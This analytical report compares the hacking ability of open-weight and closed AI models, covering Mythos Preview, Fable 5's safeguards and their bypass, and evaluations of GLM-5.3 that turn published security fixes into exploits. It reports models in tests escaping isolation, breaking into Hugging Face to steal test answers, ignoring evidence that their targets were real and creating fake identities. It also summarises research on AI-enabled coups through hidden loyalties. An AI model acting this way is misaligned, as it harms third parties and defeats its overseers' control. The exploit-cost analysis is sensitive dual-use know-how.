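An open-weight model can nearly match the best closed models from four months earlier and still score far below newer ones if closed models have suddenly improved in between. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much on ExploitBench as a model released two months before it. AISI counted the April models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It warned that a short lag behind the February models did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the April ones.

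The two measures can move in opposite directions, as this example with invented scores shows. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and 80 in April, and nothing better appears until autumn.

| New open-weight model | Score | Points behind the best closed model | Months since a closed model it equals or beats | Months since a closed model first equalled or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
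| June | 50 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| September | 65 | 15 | 7 | 5 |

By September the gap had halved, but the lag had grown from four months to five or seven, depending on how it is measured. Nobody can know the lag after a jump until an open-weight model catches up.

In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160 points, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October.

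Epoch AI and AISI measured the lag differently, so their results don't show that it had grown since AISI's study. Epoch AI uses different tests and counts back from October, while AISI counted back from each model's release. Some of Epoch AI's scores also rest on only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart caution. The October scores do suggest that an open-weight model had come close to the April jump within about half a year.

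### The lag outside hacking

Open-weight models have tended to trail closed ones by somewhat less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests. By May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. So the general lag was steady or slightly longer over a period in which AISI saw the hacking lag shrink.

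*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the latest figures, which count the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest US open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

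K3.1 Pro's general lag of 64 days cannot be used to estimate its lag in hacking. When Moonshot introduced the model in October, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An open-weight developer can therefore choose to make the hacking lag longer than the general lag, at least until somebody trains the ability back in.

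| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, single tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months, as of October |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
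| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored 91% and 93% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, where a model rewrites software in another programming language, they scored 42% and 80%. CAISI created PortBench and kept it private, so developers could not have trained on its problems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its own uncontaminated test. Clark, whose company competes with Moonshot, suspected that Moonshot had similarly tuned K3 to popular tests at the expense of other tasks.

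### Why the lag is as short as it is

American officials mainly blame distillation for how much Chinese models have caught up. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. In the same article, an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason for the catch-up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

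It is uncertain how much hacking ability a model can gain by training on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain K3's poor hacking scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so the answers Moonshot could collect would have contained few attacks. If that is right, a large developer's safeguards restrict its own customers and also slow the spread of hacking ability to models it doesn't control.

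The theory implies that a distilled model should trail closed models by more in hacking than in general ability. K3 seems to fit, but GLM-5.2 does not, since CAISI found it level with a December model overall and a February model in hacking. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much distillation went into either model, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the theory. A simpler explanation for K3's scores is that closed models had just made a large jump in hacking and K3 had not yet caught up.

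A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that models built by covert distillation look comparable to the originals on selected tests but do not match their full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

Developers can also improve a model without a stronger one to copy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the same underlying model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. It suits hacking because a computer can often check whether an attack worked. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had AI agents build practice tasks for GLM-5.3.

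Published methods make it easier to repeat a developer's work, because a new entrant can skip some of the experiments the first developer had to pay for. Moonshot, for example, promised a research paper along with K3's weights. It is hard to say how many months such papers save, because entrants may also be using distillation.

Reinforcement learning on a large model takes a great deal of computing power, which gives the incumbents a clear advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting chips abroad, which a US rule of November 2026 restricts. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expected the time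 between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely.

Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model started equally close to the frontier. If a model is four months behind at release and its successor arrives six months later, the average lag over that time is seven months. With a year between releases, the average is ten months. But attackers can switch to the best open-weight model available, and not all open-weight models come from China. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind on general ability, and restrictions on Chinese companies' chips would not slow its successors.

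## Claude Mythos Preview: what a large developer can restrict, and what it cannot

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. It was one of the two April models behind the jump in hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to search for flaws in important software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software would also get access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

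This was a staged release, in which selected testers or defenders get a model before everyone else. Anthropic expected other developers to match its capabilities soon, so the benefit depended on how much defenders could fix before then.

The first finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. They also included a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

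Anthropic reported in an update that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures for these show how slowly flaws are fixed after they are found.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
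| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Of the 530 reported flaws, 14% had a known patch. Only the model had rated some of these flaws, because certain maintainers asked for reports straight away. The count was early, since developers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches. But several maintainers, many of them volunteers, were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

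A patch also protects only those who install it. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, and the difference can show an attacker where the flaw was. A burst of patches may therefore expose organisations that are slow to update, until they do. The head start was also short, since by October Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index.

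### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of test results and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 with similar scores on several tests and no catastrophe had followed. Some of those similar scores came from comparisons with an early version of Mythos Preview, and others came from tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

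Most of these tests measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find a flaw first, and Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding them. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

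The best counter-example is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, though curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. By contrast, Anthropic cites Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. That comparison doesn't settle the matter either, unless Mozilla searched equally hard both times.

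If Epoch AI is right, withholding Mythos Preview kept a real advance in exploitation away from attackers for some months, but the defensive half of Anthropic's plan depended less on the new model. That half relied mainly on finding flaws, which public models already did well, so $100 million of credits for an older model might have achieved a good part of it. Business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though it helped that they were repairing their own code. Mythos Preview's one clear advantage for defenders was that it could test a suspected flaw by building the attack. This left fewer false alarms for people to check, which mattered because defenders were short of staff time.

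### The public version

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-level model for general use, but it released one 18 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had expanded access from a handful of approved users to the general public.

The new release was one underlying model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, but only the Glasswing partners initially got Claude Mythos 5, which had its hacking safeguards lifted. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check the conversation for signs of misuse. When they detect a request that involves hacking, biology or chemistry, or that looks like part of a distillation campaign, the older and weaker Claude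 Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Switching flagged sessions to a weaker model makes sense when nearly all of them come from innocent users. Suppose that attackers account for 100 of a million sessions, and that the classifiers catch all 100 but flag 5% of sessions, or 50,000. Only one flagged session in 500 then belongs to an attacker. Closing every flagged account would be absurd, but most of the innocent users can accept a somewhat worse answer. All these figures are invented except the 5%, but serious attackers are surely a small minority of customers.

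Anthropic said the safeguards had improved over the intervening months, and outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a technique that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour. UK government testers had made some progress towards one in a short trial. Closed models' safeguards do fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

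### What control over the service allows

A developer that runs its own model can give different people different levels of access. By October 2026 Anthropic had three levels for security professionals, who had to apply and qualify for each. The model can therefore help with a request to build a working attack or refuse it, depending on who is asking. This is useful in security because a defender testing a system does much the same work as a criminal breaking into it.

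The developer can also monitor what customers do over time. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the model through another company's cloud. A filter that judges one exchange at a time may miss an attack divided into many harmless-looking requests, but investigators can use stored records to connect those requests. This reduces privacy, because innocent customers' work is stored too.

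Once a developer recognises an operation, it can ban the accounts involved, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with those behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. A ban does not remove what the operators have already published or stop them from switching to a downloadable model. Such campaigns are also far less harmful than catastrophic misuse.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to fix or withdraw the model later, and Anthropic had to do both within a month. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify some software flaws. The order barred foreign nationals anywhere from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality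 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. On that evidence, the bypass added little risk. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the classifier in place for every customer.

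The episode shows that withdrawing access is powerful but crude. Anthropic could not exclude one group, so it cut off hospitals and hobbyists along with any attackers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers now had to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

### Startups and hosting companies

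A startup that sells a programming assistant built on Fable 5 gets many of these controls without building them. Anthropic's classifiers still check its customers' requests, which Anthropic also records, and new fixes reach the startup's product automatically. The startup also inherits the drawbacks, since a product that relied only on Fable 5 would have stopped working on 12 June. The controls also have a weakness, because Anthropic may see only the startup's account and not the thousands of people using its product. In that case, only the startup can identify who sent a suspicious request, and closing its account would cut off everyone else.

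A startup that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to provide its own safeguards, and the model may have few built in. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The startup can add filters and check its customers, but the model's developer will not notice if it doesn't.

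A hosting company runs open-weight models for many such startups and for individuals. It sees traffic from all its customers, so it can spot patterns more easily than they can. It can also refuse to offer a particular model, but a customer it turns away can take the same weights to another host. A host that rents out bare machines instead of a finished service may not even know which model is running.

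| Control | Developer of a closed model | Startup building on it | Startup running an open-weight model | Host of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | On direct customers | On its own users | On its own users | On direct customers |
| Monitoring | All traffic | Its own traffic, which the developer also sees | Its own traffic | Traffic on its service |
| Bans | Shut the user out of the model, barring a new account | Shut the user out of the product | Shut the user out of the product | Send the user to another host |
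| Later fixes | Reach everyone | Arrive from the developer | Cover its own copy | Cover its own copies |
| Withdrawal | Complete | Comes from the developer | Ends its own service only | Ends its own service only |

The costs of these controls also grow differently. Checking identity costs about the same for each customer, so a firm with few customers pays little in total. Running a filter costs something for each request. Developing a good classifier, hiring experts to attack it and keeping investigators on call cost nearly as much for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, and it later set up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of new bypasses. Protecting the weights and internal systems is another large fixed cost. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150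 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Suppose a basic safeguards team costs $10 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the team, and a startup with $20 million would spend half. The startup will probably go without a team or hire a much smaller one. A startup that builds on a large developer's closed service avoids this problem because all the developer's customers share the expense. Incumbents therefore have a safety advantage that has little to do with how much they care about safety.

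Ready-made tools can lower the fixed cost of safeguards for everyone else. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French developer Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A responsible startup could add it to a downloaded model at modest expense, but an attacker running the same model at home would leave it out.

### Accidents in the developers' own tests

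These controls help little when the danger comes from a developer's own computers. Between January and July 2026, models from each of the four largest US developers entered real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability.

| Developer | Models | Circumstances | Systems entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased prototype | Models broke out of an isolated test | Hugging Face, plus accounts on other services |
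| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (early version), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Misconfiguration left a test connected to the internet | Several organisations |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, according to *The Information* | Misconfiguration of the same kind | One company |
| Google | Gemini | Test run by an outside company | Three companies |

Irregular, the company that evaluated Kimi K3, was running the Meta test. Its spokesperson said the cause was exactly the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular also ran the Google test, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), so one supplier's mistake could affect several incumbents at once. In a separate test in July, the UK's AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. *Mythos 5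 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Its September assessment was harsher, finding that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The unreleased research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, but it usually carried on attacking when Anthropic reran the episode from various points. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

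The OpenAI case was the most serious technically. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were being tested on exploiting software flaws and could reach only an internal service for installing software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They then broke into its production systems and took the answers from its database.

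All these cases count as accidents, not misuse. The tests also deliberately removed safeguards that the public versions normally have. Anthropic found that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth.

They still matter to the question of misuse. UK AISI had said only that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly secured systems, and had left defended ones to future tests. Hugging Face had defenders who detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the models had taken data. Someone who deliberately gave the same models the same freedom could presumably get at least as far. In July 2026, the people best placed to do that worked for the incumbents or their testing partners.

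### How Hugging Face defended itself

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone there knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Its AI tools had separated the suspicious activity from routine entries in its security records. To reconstruct what had happened, investigators had to review more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained many real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

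The safeguards had therefore hindered the victim but not the attacker, a set of OpenAI models running with reduced refusals. Hugging Face said this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. Advance approval would probably have kept its requests from being blocked, but it would not have kept the data in-house. Any such programme also leaves out organisations that don't think to apply until they are under attack.

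Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded more broadly that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's coverage of the dispute, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, arguing that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and it has AI engineers and spare computers that a hospital lacks. Its experience is good evidence that a skilled defender can benefit from open weights, but much weaker evidence that other defenders can.

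### Unreleased models, theft and insiders

Restricting a model's release does not remove the risk inside the company that made it. OpenAI never intended to release its prototype, which was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. Anthropic's research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Outsiders learned about both models because something went wrong with them, so public lists of the strongest models are likely to understate what large developers have.

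Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and would then have everything that a downloader of an open-weight model has. Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and in April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These steps make theft harder for outsiders and for most employees. A state that stole the weights anyway would have good reason to keep them to itself, so theft would not necessarily give small actors the capability.

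An insider may not need to steal a model to misuse it, because employees and outside testers sometimes have legitimate access to a version with reduced safeguards. The Glasswing partners had access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards. Monitoring can cover these people too, as long as whoever reads the alerts is independent of them.

That condition fails when the danger comes from the people in charge. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper discusses three ways this could help a small group take over. Leaders might deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a few people might have exclusive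 access to capabilities such as weapons development, strategy or hacking. The small group could be a company's leaders, or a head of state working with them.

There is no known case of this, and the argument concerns systems able to replace people across much of a government or army. But a successful coup could disable courts and elections, which a society needs as much as its power supply. Account bans would not stop the people who decide whom to ban. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties, firm rules on how leaders may use AI, and sharing powerful capabilities among several parties so that none has exclusive access.

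The last recommendation is in tension with tight restriction, which limits criminals' access by concentrating the capability in fewer hands. Project Glasswing partly shared the capability by letting about 50 organisations, including several of Anthropic's rivals, use Mythos Preview. But Anthropic controlled the service they used, and when it suspended Mythos 5 on 12 June, the partners lost access to that model along with everyone else.

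## GLM-5.3: similar hacking ability in a model anyone can download

On 14 August 2026, four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a model with nearly the same hacking ability, and promised to let anyone download it (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use it. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

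Two weeks is far less than the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw, so many of the flaws the partners found may still have been unpatched when the weights came out. Z.ai published the weights at the end of August under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The company had acknowledged at the launch that it would have no control over what people did with the model after that.

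eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and that Z.ai credits all the gains to additional training, mainly reinforcement learning. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so any other company with enough computing power could have attempted the same thing.

eWeek puts the model's size at 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts it at 320 billion. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 350 or 160 gigabytes, and a private user would need about five or three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier, they would cost $360 or $216 a day, compared with about $1,300 for Kimi K3. A criminal group could afford either, and an individual could afford a few days.

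### How close it came to Mythos Preview

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that the models the company had expected in April "have now arrived". They judged GLM-5.3's safeguards so weak that its release significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors.

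In *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), the blogger Jeroen Vonk compares the main results of both assessments. According to Vonk, Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts to build a complete attack in ExploitBench, the test based on known Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
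| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks per attempt | 50 of 410 (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2: 0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Best open-weight result the company has recorded |

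Anthropic found almost no gap on ExploitBench and CAISI found a wide one, mostly because they compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model from April, while CAISI used the best US result it had by September. CAISI's figures also put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, which had scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2. If CAISI scored both models the same way, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, but the best closed models had improved since April. CAISI's combined measure put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models, and four months before August is also April.

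The two also counted successes differently. A model with a 12% chance of building a complete attack on each attempt would have a 32% chance of at least one success in three attempts (1 − 0.88³), and partial credit would raise its score further. A success rate per attempt also doesn't show how many flaws the model can exploit. GLM-5.3 made 410 attempts, ten at each of 41 flaws. Its 50 successes could mean that it succeeded on all ten attempts at five flaws and failed on the rest, or that it succeeded once or twice on nearly every flaw.

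Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit if customers or governments came to distrust downloadable models. Vonk notes that Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could reflect both real concern and commercial interest. The finding also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, which it based on a forecast that others would soon catch up. But CAISI's numbers support the same finding, so the conflict of interest matters less for the claim about capability than for Anthropic's judgment of how dangerous the release was.

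Anthropic saw the results on open-source programs as evidence that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. GLM-5.3's four successes in a hundred, against none for GLM-5.2, would be weak evidence alone, but the British and American institutes' tests in July make it more convincing, because GLM-5.2 never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at building attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

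*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Irregular's multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.3 used its access to one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. But the model left ten of the 13 scenarios incomplete, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it trailed the leading models.

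One of Irregular's tests may overstate how well GLM-5.3 finds real flaws. Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to locate them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Memory helps with a planted flaw because the altered lines differ from the remembered ones, but a real flaw is usually in the original too. Closed models have also relied on memory in Irregular's tests, so the problem doesn't necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better than its rivals.

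### Turning published repairs into attacks

Firefox is open source and has about 200 million users. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw, the new code becomes public before users receive the updated browser. During this interval, known as the patch gap, attackers can use the new code to find the flaw in the version people are still running. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise, or access to a leading closed model.

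*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how three Epoch AI researchers and their colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. For each version, they gave the model up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only information that was public when that version came out. GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the fastest in 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on the user's computer. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

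The result of six successes out of six is less general than it sounds, because the attacks on the most recent versions were not independent tests. A published repair did not reveal enough to defeat Firefox's other protections, so those attacks all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. The researchers told Mozilla about the flaw, and Firefox 159.0 fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. A criminal would have kept it secret and could have kept using it until somebody else noticed.

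Similar attempts on Chrome, which also cost about $100,000, failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attempts with better instructions or a newer open-weight model might succeed.

The team bought access to GLM-5.3 from several providers, including Z.ai, rather than running it privately, and no provider stopped the work. The providers may have had good reason not to intervene, because the experiment was legitimate research and they would have needed to tell it apart from a real attack.

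### What an attack costs

The $1,000 per version leaves out more than $100,000 that the team had already spent on API charges for research and set-up. Part of this went on building a realistic offline copy of the target and part on preliminary tests. If F is the set-up cost, m the cost of each further attack and n the number of attacks for which the set-up remains useful, then:

average cost per attack = m + F ÷ n

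With F at $100,000 and m at $1,000, the average falls quickly.

| Firefox versions attacked | Average cost if the attacker pays for the set-up | Average cost if the attacker copies it free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 | $17,667 | $1,000 |
| 52 (one year of weekly releases) | $2,923 | $1,000 |

A small actor planning a single attack would face a six-figure bill, while a well-funded group could spread the same cost over a year. But the high fixed cost protects against small actors only until one capable team shares its set-up, which is mostly software and know-how and therefore easy to copy. If the well-funded group sold its set-up to 30 buyers for $5,000 each, it would take in $150,000, more than recovering its costs, and each buyer could carry out a first attack for $6,000. If somebody leaked the set-up instead, a first attack would cost $1,000.

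Fast repairs also raise costs, even for attackers who got their tools free, because the tools keep breaking. Mozilla's repair on 27 October removed a part that the latest attacks depended on, so anyone with a copy would have had to find a replacement. If a set-up lasts for only six versions, the team that built it can't get its average cost below $17,667. That team wouldn't have to start from nothing, though, since the offline copy and the lessons about directing the model would still be useful.

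These figures exclude wages. Each covers an attack on one browser version, which many people use. If 10,000 people visited the attacker's page before the next update, a $1,000 attack would cost 10 cents per victim and a $101,000 attack about $10. Attracting those visitors would take more work and money.

#### Why another team paid $20

Anthropic reported a working attack on Chrome that cost $20.40, while Epoch AI's attempt failed after it spent $100,000. Vonk explains that the teams started from different places. Anthropic's researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, a Chrome flaw that was already known, and the model built a working attack in eight hours with 20 minutes of human attention. Epoch AI's model had to work out from recent fixes which flaws might be useful, then make an attack work against the version of Chrome people were currently installing.

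The two figures also measure different things. The $20.40 is what the tokens for one successful run would have cost at Z.ai's prices, and it excludes what Anthropic's specialists had spent learning to direct models at browsers. Epoch AI's $100,000 for Chrome is the cost of an entire unsuccessful effort. The closest comparison is with the $1,000 Firefox runs, which still cost about 50 times as much. A smaller model and a much easier starting point could plausibly account for most of the difference.

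In another Anthropic session, more like Epoch AI's, a researcher had the full GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser, which Vonk doesn't name. The model worked for a day and needed less than an hour of the researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them to read a visitor's files. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This suggests that a specialist can get results from the model without a six-figure research programme, though Vonk doesn't give the session's cost.

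For a small actor, the $20 figure is relevant mainly to attacks on victims who haven't updated their software. Browser updates usually fix known flaws, so an attacker has to find a newer one. Organisations that take months to install updates remain open to cheaper attacks that use the known flaws.

### The forecasts of April

GLM-5.3's release made it possible to check predictions people had made when Mythos Preview appeared. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, later collected several of these warnings. On 7 April Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagined attackers who had Mythos Preview and knew of flaws in nearly all software that no one else had found, and concluded, "It would be chaos." On 10 April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals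 or hostile states got the model.

On 28 April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) made the more modest forecast that attackers would exploit known but unpatched flaws more often over the following months, which would raise the risk of data breaches and large service failures.

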